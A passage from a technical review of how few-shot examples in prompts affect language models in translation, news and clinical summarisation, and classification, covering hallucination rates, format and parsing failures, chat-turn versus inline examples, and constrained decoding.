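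Other researchers have since adopted mixed training. In *DragFT*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models with 13 billion weights on prompts with up to two examples, chosen for their similarity to the source sentence. They also replaced technical terms in the source with dictionary translations. With both changes, Llama 2's BLEU score for German-to-English legal text rose from 32.3 to 53.9 and its COMET score from 81.7 to 86.8. Much of that gain could come from fine-tuning on legal text or from the dictionary, so it doesn't measure how much the examples helped.

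Zheng and colleagues also tried the prompts on GPT-4o without fine-tuning it. Its BLEU score rose in all six combinations of subject and direction. COMET rose in four but fell slightly for legal and medical translation into German. Part of the improvement in BLEU may therefore have come from matching the expected terms, without much change in the quality of the whole sentence.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

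Examples could still badly damage translations by a model that was not fine-tuned specifically for translation. In *Exploring In-context Example Generation for Machine Translation*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3.1 models translate from English into five languages with little available training data. They compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing four fixed examples of high-quality human translation. The table gives COMET scores without and with the examples.

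| Target language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 72.1 → 75.9 | 79.8 → 80.6 |
| Khmer | 62.0 → 65.0 | 72.7 → 51.1 |
| Pashto | 53.9 → 57.9 | 67.5 → 65.7 |
| Zulu | 23.3 → 24.7 | 37.8 → 38.9 |
| Swahili | 60.6 → 61.3 | 72.9 → 71.6 |

The 8B model improved in every language, while the 70B model lost 21.6 points in Khmer. Lee and colleagues checked whether an unlucky choice of examples had caused the loss by repeating the Khmer test ten times, each time on 100 sentences and with a different set of examples. The few-shot translations scored worse every time.

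All the Khmer outputs were in the right language, with and without examples. But with examples, the average length rose from 242 tokens to 439, and the model sometimes repeated the same strings for different sentences. This resembles BLOOM's tendency to keep generating text past the end of the translation, except that here the examples caused it. The COMET scores don't distinguish extra text from bad translation, so trimming the outputs might have recovered some of the lost score.

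More relevant examples avoided the problem. Lee and colleagues had the 70B model write four English sentences similar to the one it had to translate, translate them, and use the results as examples. These translations were much worse than the human ones, yet the Khmer score was 72.4, almost the same as without examples, and the outputs were no longer than usual. So for a language the model knows poorly, a mediocre translation of a similar sentence can be a better example than a good translation of an unrelated one.

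Studies from 2026 still find benefits from well-chosen examples when the language is rare. *A Komi-Yazva--Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol* (2026) tested translation involving Komi-Yazva, a small minority language in Russia, with zero, four and eight examples. The researchers retrieved examples for each sentence instead of using a fixed set. Scores rose considerably with the first four examples and changed little with the next four. Scores for individual sentences usually varied more with examples than without, so a higher average did not mean that every translation was better. This fits the LLaMA results, although greater variation alone isn't evidence of collapse.

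For common languages, better instructions can help more than examples. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) measured how well models adapted a translation to its audience and purpose. With Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, choosing examples similar to the sentence being translated raised the adaptation score by 2.9 points, while explicit instructions raised it by 11.1. With the 27-billion-parameter version, the gains were 1.2 and 9.1 points.

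These average scores can't show whether the collapses that Alves and colleagues counted still occur in current models, because a failure in one sentence out of fifty would barely change an average, especially if other sentences improved. The 2025 Khmer result shows that large general models had such failures too. For the newest models, a count of good zero-shot translations that fail when examples are added to the prompt would be more informative than another average.

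Developers of specialised translation models can avoid the question by leaving out examples. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes versions of Gemma 3 that Google's translation researchers trained and tested with a single zero-shot prompt. The prompt tells the model to produce only the translation, without explanations or commentary, and the researchers recommend that users keep its wording. They used general instructions for 30% of the training data in the first stage to stop the models from specialising too narrowly. Researchers who test general models still often include examples. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports tests of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 with eight examples.

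Fine-tuning may also make other kinds of help in the prompt redundant, such as hints about terminology. Yu and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing sLLM Translation for the Construction Domain via Fine-tuning and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a small Gemma 3 model on Korean building-site slang. They gave it the correct English for any special term in the sentence. This raised the original model's COMET score from 0.770 to 0.846, compared with 0.833 from fine-tuning alone. The same hints did not improve the fine-tuned model's score, which Yu and Kim interpret as a sign that it had already learned the terms.

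Fine-tuned models can introduce factual errors even when the prompt contains no examples. Professional translators marked errors in the output of TranslateGemma and the original Gemma 3 for ten language pairs. The largest TranslateGemma model did better than Gemma 3 on most pairs but worse on Japanese to English, with an error score of 13.4 against 11.6. Google's researchers traced the decline to mistranslated names; other kinds of error in that pair became less common.

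## Summarising news articles

The examples in the translation studies were mostly good translations, but one large test of news summarisation used examples whose summaries contained facts missing from the articles. Adding five such examples to the prompt lowered the share of faithful summaries by OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model from 97% to 77%. The model already wrote relevant summaries without examples, so the fall can't be due to it attempting more inputs, as it might be for Vicuna on WebNLG.

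### Ten models and two news datasets

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, tested ten models on 100 articles from each of two datasets. CNN/DailyMail pairs articles from the two news sites with their bullet-point highlights, and XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The datasets' summaries are called references.

The zero-shot prompt gave the article and asked for a summary in three sentences, or in one sentence for XSum. The few-shot prompt added five articles with their reference summaries, taken from the training data. The models could read only a limited amount of text, so the researchers used very short articles of 50 to 150 tokens. They picked the XSum articles by hand because random selection sometimes produced unreadable text.

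The researchers tested three sizes of GPT-3 and three of InstructGPT with both prompts, and four other models with only the few-shot prompt. They also included Pegasus and BRIO, two models fine-tuned to summarise news. For each summary, three crowd workers judged whether the article supported it (faithfulness, yes or no) and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

The table shows the percentage of faithful summaries, first without examples and then with five.

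| Source of the summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million weights | 29 → 86 | 26 → no output |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 29 → 97 | 77 → 75 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 76 → 99 | 80 → 69 |
| InstructGPT, 350 million | 88 → 84 | 81 → 63 |
| InstructGPT, 6.7 billion | 97 → 96 | 96 → 85 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 99 → 98 | 97 → 77 |
| Four other models, five examples only | 94 to 99 | 63 to 74 |
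| Pegasus and BRIO, fine-tuned | 97 and 94 | 57 and 58 |
| References | 84 | 37 |

The other two ratings, again without and with examples, were:

| Model | CNN/DailyMail coherence | CNN/DailyMail relevance | XSum coherence | XSum relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 1.92 → 3.73 | 1.84 → 3.85 | 2.03 → – | 1.90 → – |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 1.77 → 3.87 | 1.93 → 4.17 | 3.16 → 4.19 | 3.39 → 3.36 |
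| GPT-3, 175 billion | 2.65 → 3.95 | 3.50 → 4.34 | 2.78 → 4.69 | 3.52 → 4.03 |
| InstructGPT, 350 million | 4.02 → 3.84 | 4.26 → 4.07 | 3.90 → 3.54 | 3.87 → 3.07 |
| InstructGPT, 6.7 billion | 4.24 → 4.30 | 4.59 → 4.43 | 4.27 → 4.28 | 4.34 → 3.80 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 4.15 → 4.13 | 4.60 → 4.49 | 4.41 → 4.83 | 4.28 → 4.33 |

### Base models gained and instruction-tuned models lost

Examples in the prompt got the base models to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles. Without them, even the largest GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction. Its summary of an article about a £140,000 handbag wrongly called the bag the most expensive in the world, then ended with an unrelated line asking for the main idea of the article. With examples, all three sizes of GPT-3 improved on every rating.

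Part of the rise in faithfulness probably comes from fewer off-prompt outputs, which the raters had no separate label for. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, avoids this mixture by reporting how often a model responds, the share of unsupported facts in its responses, and a score that combines the two.

On XSum, examples made the two larger base GPT-3 models much more coherent but no more faithful, and the smallest produced only empty outputs. The largest model's faithfulness fell from 80% to 69%, possibly because a base model without examples may mostly repeat the article, which is faithful even if it is a poor summary.

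All three InstructGPT models became less faithful on XSum. The formula used earlier for the WebNLG error rates gives rough 95% intervals for the change:

| Model | Change in faithful summaries (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 350 million | −18 | −30 to −6 |
| InstructGPT, 6.7 billion | −11 | −19 to −3 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | −20 | −29 to −11 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | −11 | −23 to +1 |

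These intervals are probably too wide, because the three workers' ratings of each article are counted as a single verdict. Even so, the fall in faithfulness for each InstructGPT model is larger than chance would easily explain. For the largest model, 3% of summaries were unfaithful without examples and 23% with them. Adding examples must therefore have replaced a faithful summary with an unfaithful one for at least 20 of the 100 articles. These are breaks, as defined in the paired experiment described earlier, and they outnumber the fixes by 20.

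The coherence of that model's summaries also rose from 4.41 to 4.83. Someone who judged the prompts by how well the summaries read would therefore have preferred the one that produced more unsupported statements.

### Why XSum summaries go beyond the article

Zhang and colleagues blame the references. Raters judged only 37% of XSum's references faithful, a lower share than for the summaries of any model that received examples. The cause is how Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built the dataset in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* They collected 226,711 BBC articles that each opened with a one-sentence introduction, typically by the journalist who wrote the article. The web pages labelled this sentence, so software could find it. The researchers removed it from the article and used it as the summary.

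In one example, the introduction reports that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The rest of the article starts with the authorities saying where "the incident" took place. Journalists don't need to repeat everything they said in the introduction, so removing it can remove the only mention of a name, date or place.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often XSum's reference summaries contain information that their articles don't support. Three annotators compared 500 references with their articles. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked at least one word as unsupported. More references added information from outside the article (73.1%) than misrepresented something in it (7.4%). One reference added that a London mayoral election was in 2016, although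 the article did not mention the year.

The CNN/DailyMail highlights accompanied complete articles, and raters found 84% of the highlights faithful. When these highlights were used as examples, the InstructGPT models' faithfulness fell by only one to four points. This supports the idea that unsupported facts in XSum's references caused the larger falls on XSum. But the two datasets also differ in the length and style of their summaries, and the benchmark had no test with corrected XSum examples.

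### Copying a fact and copying a habit

A flawed example can mislead a model into copying a fact, so that a name from the example appears in the summary of an unrelated article. The fine-tuned translation models that Alves and colleagues tested sometimes copied text from their examples in this way. Software can catch many of these errors by searching the output for wording from the examples.

The model may also learn from the examples to add facts. If the example summaries repeatedly include years or job titles that their articles lack, the model may add one to the next summary. The added detail fits the new story and doesn't appear in the examples, so the same search would miss it.

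Adding information that isn't in the article is riskier for a model than for a journalist. Journalists know the story, so the additions in BBC introductions are presumably true, but a model has to rely on memory or guess. When Maynez and colleagues checked four models trained on XSum, they judged over 90% of the information added from outside the article to be wrong. That figure may be slightly too high, because they accepted a summary as true only if all three annotators agreed.

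When an early GPT model fine-tuned on XSum summarised the article about the mayoral election, it correctly supplied the missing year. But it also described a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin who wanted to be Labour's candidate. The real politician was Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination.

The ratings by Zhang and colleagues don't show whether InstructGPT copied facts from the examples in its prompt or picked up the reference summaries' habit of adding details the article doesn't support. The habit seems more likely to explain most of the drop in faithfulness. Pegasus and BRIO had no examples in their prompts to copy from, and fewer than 60% of their XSum summaries were faithful. The share of faithful summaries was 97% for the largest InstructGPT without examples, 77% for the same model with five examples, 57% for Pegasus after fine-tuning, and 37% for the references themselves.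 The models differ in other ways, but one would expect this order if more exposure to the references strengthened the habit.

Less faithful summaries can get higher automatic scores. ROUGE-L, a common measure, depends on the longest sequence of words that an output shares with the reference, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. On CNN/DailyMail, systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be more faithful, with a rank correlation of 0.54. On XSum the correlation was −0.27, so a developer who used ROUGE-L to choose between prompts could easily pick the one that produced less faithful summaries.

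Researchers disagree about whether adding a true detail that is not in the source is an error. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they improve the summary, but Ravichander and colleagues count even those as hallucinations. The stricter rule is easier to apply and makes more sense for medical records, where a reader may be unable to check an added detail.

### Doctors' summaries, original and cleaned

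A clinical study included the comparison missing from the news benchmark. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had models explain a hospital stay to the patient in plain language. The models worked from the section of the medical record describing the course of the stay, and the reference summaries were the instructions doctors had written for patients going home.

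Two sixth-year medical students found 286 unsupported or contradicted details in 100 of the doctors' summaries. As with the BBC introductions, most were probably not mistakes, since doctors may use other parts of the record or information that nobody wrote down. The researchers then made a cleaned version of each summary by removing or replacing the unsupported details.

They gave GPT-4 either no examples, five original summaries or five cleaned ones, each paired with its source. They also fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 100 original or 100 cleaned summaries. Each version summarised the same 20 hospital stays, and the students judged the summaries in shuffled order so that they couldn't tell which model had written which. The students counted hallucinations and missing key facts separately. The table gives averages per summary.

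| Model and examples | Hallucinations | Missing key facts | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, none | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |
| GPT-4, five original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, five cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |

GPT-4's results follow the expected pattern, but the counts are small. In 20 summaries per condition, it produced 9 hallucinations with no examples, 14 with the original examples and 8 with the cleaned ones. A rough 95% interval for the effect of cleaning the examples runs from 0.8 fewer hallucinations per summary to 0.2 more, and Hegselmann and colleagues call the difference marginal. The students labelled most of GPT-4's hallucinations "unsupported word", a general label that typically indicates a more complex error than specific ones such as "unsupported medication".

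With both kinds of example, the summaries missed slightly more facts, plausibly because the examples were short. The doctors' summaries averaged 113 words across the full dataset, and GPT-4 wrote shorter summaries after seeing some of them. Cleaning an example removes its unsupported facts but leaves it just as brief, so a user who wants complete summaries should also check what the examples leave out.

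The effect was clearer in Llama 2. After fine-tuning on the original summaries, it averaged 2.60 hallucinations, close to the doctors' own 2.86. Cleaning the training data lowered this to 1.55 with almost no change in missing facts. In one test, the source mentioned that the patient took metformin, a diabetes drug. The model trained on the original summaries told the patient to increase the dose to 1,000 mg twice a day, which the source did not support, while the model trained on the cleaned ones told the patient to continue the usual medications. Both models invented an instruction to keep taking antibiotics at home.

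### Medical studies from 2025 and 2026

Fine-tuning on doctors' summaries has a similar effect on a newer model. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, used the same clinical data with Llama 3.1 8B. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each summary counted 29 hallucinations before fine-tuning and 57 after it. These are the categories that changed most, along with contradictions:

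| Type of hallucination | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 8 | 15 |
| Unsupported procedure | 2 | 11 |
| Unsupported medication | 1 | 8 |
| Contradiction of the source | 8 | 7 |

The model added many more medical details but contradicted the source about as often as before, as would be expected if it had learned to add facts without becoming worse at reading the source. Its coherence rating rose from 3.83 to 4.43, much as InstructGPT's had on XSum. GPT-5, without examples or fine-tuning, had 36 hallucinations. This doesn't show that it did worse than GPT-4 in the earlier study, because different annotators counted the errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

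Examples can also help with facts. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o condense a patient's history and current complaint into one sentence. Without examples, the model often presented events from earlier visits as part of the current one, so they added three examples from similar cases, each with a one-sentence summary written by an emergency physician. They don't report error counts for the two prompts, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

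In the final test, where the prompt included examples, other physicians rated the model's sentences 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the original physicians' sentences 3.40. The raters checked both only against notes from earlier hospital stays. The original physicians had also seen the patient, so some of their sentences may have lost marks for true details that were not in the notes. If so, the examples contained unsupported facts like those in XSum, yet the model still scored well for accuracy.

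Another approach is to show the model mistakes to avoid. *Med-HEAL* (2026) put examples of hallucinations in prompts for answering questions about hospital discharge notes. All five models tested did 1% to 9% better than with zero-shot prompts, and the gains were statistically significant for three. Results from question answering may not carry over to summaries.

Adding examples to the prompt lowered one model's overall score and raised another's in *YaleNLP @ PerAnsSumm 2025* (2025), which covers summaries of answers to health questions. GPT-4o scored 0.418 without examples, 0.389 with three that people had chosen and 0.407 with three that software had selected for similarity. The best set of three raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 0.279 to 0.299. These scores don't separate invented content from omissions.

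Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, do separate them, though for a simpler task than summarising. They asked models to list the diseases named in biomedical texts. With one example in the prompt, the number that LLaMA 2 13B found correctly rose from 148 to 449 out of 960. Chen and colleagues note that wrong answers also increased. The published F1 scores imply a rise from roughly 230 to 950, counting names with a word too many or too few as wrong. The share of the model's answers that were wrong therefore rose from about 61% to 68%.

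## Classification tasks where examples caused format failures

Examples usually make a model more likely to answer in the requested format, regardless of their effect on accuracy, but in classification they have sometimes made it less likely. Software has to read the short label the model outputs, so one extra word before a correct label can cause a failure. It isn't always clear whether the model, the prompt or the software caused it.

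### What FLARE counted as a failure

Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025), in *FLARE*, had GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 texts about elections into six types of manipulation: emotion, impersonation, polarization, trolling, conspiracy and discrediting. They compared three prompts:

- a zero-shot prompt that briefly defined each type and asked for its name, a colon and a short explanation
- a few-shot prompt that added two labelled examples of each type, twelve in all
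- a longer prompt with formal definitions, guiding questions and one worked example of each type

The model classified every text six times with each prompt, which makes 5,400 classifications per prompt. By the stated rule, a text counted as a failure if none of the six outputs had a valid label followed by an explanation. The researchers then sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | Zero-shot | Few-shot, 12 examples | Longer prompt, 6 examples |
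|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Parsing error | 0 | 337 | 0 |
| Incomplete input | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong, forced or contradictory labels | 0 | 119 | 29 |
| Total, out of 900 texts | 13 (1.4%) | 476 (52.9%) | 44 (4.9%) |

Madhavan and colleagues report that the few-shot prompt produced 38 times as many failures as the zero-shot prompt, and that 70.8% of the few-shot failures were parsing errors. The ratio of 38 comes from dividing the rounded percentages, but the counts give a ratio closer to 37.

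A parsing error means the software couldn't read the output. The output had to start with the name of a type, so "Classification: Conspiracy" failed even if the text was an example of conspiracy. A person could easily read that answer, and one line of code could delete the extra word, just as a simple rule deleted the leaked "Output text:" label in the WebNLG study.

The format failures may have been caused by the prompt rather than the model. Madhavan and colleagues explain that the few-shot examples "added prefixes and extra text", but they don't print the prompt. If the twelve examples contained the prefix, they showed a different format from the one the instruction asked for, and the model followed the examples. The longer prompt also had worked examples and caused no parsing errors, so examples alone can't explain the failures.

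Other outputs caused parsing errors because they contained no usable label. For a text praising Tennessee for leading the country in innovation, the outputs included "Classification: None" and "Not Applicable". Those answers seem sensible, since praise for a state's economy isn't obviously manipulation, but the list of types had no such option. The zero-shot prompt caused no parsing errors, so the model must have given this text one of the six labels at least once, and the scoring counted that as a success. Some of the few-shot failures may therefore have been better answers than the zero-shot successes. The paper doesn't give separate counts for correct labels with a prefix and answers outside the list.

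The scoring also contradicts the stated rule in one case. Five of six "annotators", apparently the model's six runs, correctly chose "discrediting", yet the text was counted as a failure. The paper doesn't report how often the readable labels were right, so the 38-fold rise isn't evidence that examples made the model worse at recognising manipulation. It mainly shows that this prompt and this parser were incompatible.

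### Longer prompts and longer answers

Format failures can also grow with the number of examples. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort 200 news articles into World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology and to respond with only the category name. The prompts contained between zero and eight examples. The scores are F1, averaged over the four categories so that each counts equally:

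| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The gains for the first two models were small enough to be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B improved greatly with one example, then lost nearly all of that gain with eight. Dwivedi and Soni attribute both changes to format, but they don't publish this model's rate of unreadable outputs, so their explanation is a guess. Llama 4 Scout did best without any examples.

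The fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, increasingly wrote sentences instead of bare labels as the prompt grew. The first parser could not read most of these outputs, so the researchers wrote a more tolerant one:

| Examples | Unreadable, first parser | F1, first parser | F1, second parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
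| 5 | 76.0% | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.51 | 0.78 |

The second parser failed to read at most 2% of outputs. At five examples, the choice of parser changed the score by 0.53, far more than the examples did. Someone who relied on the first parser would have wrongly concluded that the model was useless with five examples, because its outputs were too wordy for that parser to read.

However, Dwivedi and Soni's account of the first parser is inconsistent. Their example of the problem is a long sentence that ends by naming the category World, but the code they print for this parser searches for a category name anywhere in the output, so it would have found the word. The sentence is also longer than the 20 tokens they allowed, so the output would have ended before the label.

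The printed code also could not have produced the published failure rates. Its two parsers differ mainly in how they treat variants such as "Science & Technology". At five examples, switching parsers made another 74% of the outputs readable. Only about a quarter of the articles were about science and technology, so if those outputs were all science labels, most would have been wrong and an F1 of 0.79 would have been impossible. The first parser actually used probably required an exact match.

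Even with the second parser, the model did worse with examples than without. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples make the model less accurate by leading it to deliberate instead of just naming the category. They didn't test this, and there are simpler explanations. The second parser accepts the first category name it finds, so an answer that began by mentioning the business of sports would count as Business even if it went on to choose Sports. Also, with fewer than four examples, at least one category had no example, which may have steered the model towards the others.

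### Examples in one message or in separate turns

The layout of the examples is another possible cause. Dwivedi and Soni put the instruction, the examples and the new article in one block of text, whereas the WebNLG researchers presented each example as an earlier request and answer. The second layout should be closer to the conversations that chat models are trained on.

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared the two layouts on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. In the inline version, a single user message contained two solved questions followed by the new one. In the chat version, each solved question appeared as an earlier user message and its answer letter as the model's reply. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four wordings of the instruction, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

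| Model | No examples | Two examples, inline | Two examples, chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.2 (88.1–88.3) | 66.9 (36.6–78.2) | 89.5 (89.3–89.5) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.3 (48.9–69.3) | 33.5 (26.8–40.5) | 73.1 (71.9–74.1) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.4 (65.3–70.4) | 53.6 (46.3–59.2) | 73.2 (72.9–73.6) |
| Falcon3-3B | 86.5 (86.0–87.1) | 87.8 (87.6–88.0) | 88.1 (87.9–88.2) |

Inline examples badly hurt three of the four models. With one wording of the instruction, they lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 88.2% to 36.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When the same two examples were given as chat turns, its accuracy was 89.5%. Chat-turn examples improved all four models on average and made the wording of the instruction matter much less.

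Parsing errors could not have caused these drops, because the researchers took as the model's answer whichever of the four option letters had the highest probability as the next token. This method always yields an answer, so it can't show what the model would have written. If the model was about to begin a sentence with "The", the method would still have assigned it a letter, which might not have matched the answer it was going to give. The inline examples may therefore have disrupted the form of the answer, the choice between the options, or both.

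The layout can even change which model scores higher. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points on this benchmark without examples, but lost by 16.6 points with two inline examples. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons on four benchmarks, and 15 of them involved Llama-3.2-3B.

They tried chat turns only on ARC-Easy, with one pair of examples and models of up to 3 billion parameters. Whether the same change would help Llama 3.3 70B sort news articles is unknown, but it would be easy to try.

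### The "imitation game"

In an older benchmark, CaLM, examples could improve one aspect of format while damaging another. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 28 models on 46 tasks about cause and effect. The models had to say whether one event caused another in some tasks, and give the size of an effect in others. They had to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, or a probability in JSON.

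Averaged over all the models and eight kinds of prompt, 44.5% of outputs did not follow the required format. The rate was about 11% for GPT-4 and 65% for Claude 2, so even strong models of the time varied greatly. One or three examples helped most models follow the format and raised accuracy on many tasks. On the task of calculating a treatment's average effect, three examples raised accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points, though some of that gain may have come from the software being able to read more of the answers.

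But examples also led some models into what Chen and colleagues call an "imitation game". A model would answer the question in the requested form, then write a new question in the style of the examples instead of stopping. BLOOM similarly kept adding translations, but an example made it more likely to stop. Trimming would also repair the outputs with extra questions.

Copying from the instruction was more serious. For probability questions, the prompt showed the required JSON with 0.1234 as a sample value, and some models, including GPT-4, repeatedly gave 0.1234 as their answer. Chen and colleagues recorded 61 cases in which a model gave that number for every question in a task. These answers are correctly formatted but almost certainly wrong, and a program that expects a number between 0 and 1 would accept them. A sample value that can't be a real answer, such as the word "number" in brackets,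 would at least make the copying easy to detect.

### Enforcing a format without examples

Constrained decoding removes the need to teach the format through examples. Before picking each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid output, sets the probability of every other token to zero (called masking), and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

For example, suppose a model is labelling a text in the FLARE format, where the answer must begin with the name of a type. For simplicity, assume that each word is one token and that only three tokens can come first.

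| First token | Original probability | Allowed | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.70 | No | 0 |
| Conspiracy | 0.20 | Yes | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 |
| Trolling | 0.10 | Yes | 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33 |

The divisor, 0.30, is the total original probability of the allowed tokens. The software repeats this step for every token, so for an output that obeys the format throughout,

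new probability = original probability / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

where each *Z* is the total for one step. No *Z* can be greater than one, so masking never makes a valid output less likely.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use this to prove that the method can't lower expected accuracy. The proof assumes that the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, and that the rules allow the correct answer. It also counts a correct answer as wrong if the software can't extract it.

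That last condition matters a great deal. Suppose the right label in the example is "Trolling". If the model had been free to begin with "Classification", it would have followed that word with "Trolling" 90% of the time and "Conspiracy" 10% of the time. The chance of a correct answer then depends on how one scores it:

| What counts as correct | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| The right label in the exact format | 10% | 33% |
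| The right label in any format | 73% | 33% |

The 73% in the second row is the 10% chance that the model starts with "Trolling" plus the 63% chance (0.70 × 0.90) that it reaches "Trolling" after the prefix. Masking is based only on the next token, so it blocks "Classification" even though that word was probably leading to the right answer. A researcher could honestly report that masking more than triples the model's accuracy under strict scoring, or that it cuts accuracy by more than half under lenient scoring.

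### The dispute over accuracy

The argument began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam, Wu and colleagues reported that models were less accurate when they had to reason inside a JSON structure than when they could reason freely. The company dottxt, which develops constrained decoding software, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024). According to Nguyen and colleagues, dottxt attributed the result to unfair comparisons between the constrained and unconstrained conditions. *The Format Tax* later attributed most of the accuracy loss to the prompt, because asking for JSON changes what the model writes even if no software enforces the format.

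To separate the two effects, Nguyen and colleagues compared outputs with and without enforcement, keeping the prompt and format the same. One task was to join the last letters of four names. The table's first column gives accuracy when the model reasoned inside enforced JSON. The other two columns give accuracy when the model reasoned freely and a second model, Qwen3-32B, extracted the final answer as plain text, with or without constraints.

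| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, enforced | Free reasoning, answer not enforced | Free reasoning, answer enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4 | 60.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 57.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 69.4 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 69.1 | 62.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6 | 84.1 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.0 | 86.8 | 89.9 |

Enforcing the final answer raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points for every model. Reasoning inside JSON was clearly worse for four of the six models, but it was the best option for Qwen3-8B. For the two largest Qwen3.5 models, accuracy with JSON had standard deviations of 27 and 28 points across three wordings of the task. This suggests that the prompt contributed heavily to the losses.

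Format accounts for only part of the gains from enforcement. The rules also required the answer to have exactly four letters, which gives the model some information about the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues call this a validity constraint and found that it produced gains of up to 17.4%, which were more consistent than those from enforcing the format alone. This suggests that a constraint helps most when it rules out wrong answers as well as badly formatted ones.

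The proof doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning itself, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge can improve or worsen results. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally improved results on two sets of maths problems, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of competition problems by 6.6%.

Ray explains why small models might perform worse when their reasoning, as well as their answer, has to follow the format. A model with fewer than 3 billion weights may need to write down partial sums and intermediate decisions. A rigid template makes it fit these notes around field names and quotation marks that suit the receiving software but don't help solve the problem.

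Ray's calendar test seems to conflict with the proof, because enforcing the format sharply lowered accuracy even though every output was already valid without enforcement. If the proof's assumptions had held, masking could not have made the correct entries less likely. Either the prompts differed or the enforced template excluded something that the ordinary validity check accepted, such as a different order of fields. Anyone enforcing a format should first check that the template allows the correct outputs the model already writes.

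A common compromise is to let the model reason freely and enforce the format only for the final answer. This also suits models trained to reason before answering. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version in which a marker switches the constraints on after the reasoning, which added fewer than 15 tokens per output. They also observed that few-shot examples helped models follow the answer pattern and made answers easier to extract, but did little to improve the reasoning.

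*When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a plain prompt on a set of school maths problems, but was faster than the plain prompt on harder problems from another set. The paper's own method, which improves the prompt instead, gave more answers that were both correct and readable on the school problems. With GPT-4o, the plain prompt scored 0% on this combined measure and the improved prompt scored 95.2%. Better instructions can therefore sometimes fix format failures without constrained decoding or a slower model.

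Enforcement can also hide a badly designed set of labels. It would have prevented all 337 parsing errors in FLARE, but only by making the model choose one of the six types of manipulation every time. The text praising Tennessee would have received a label such as "emotion" instead of "None". The software, which flagged "None" as a failure, would have accepted that label, so nobody would have had a reason to check it.

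## Reasoning models

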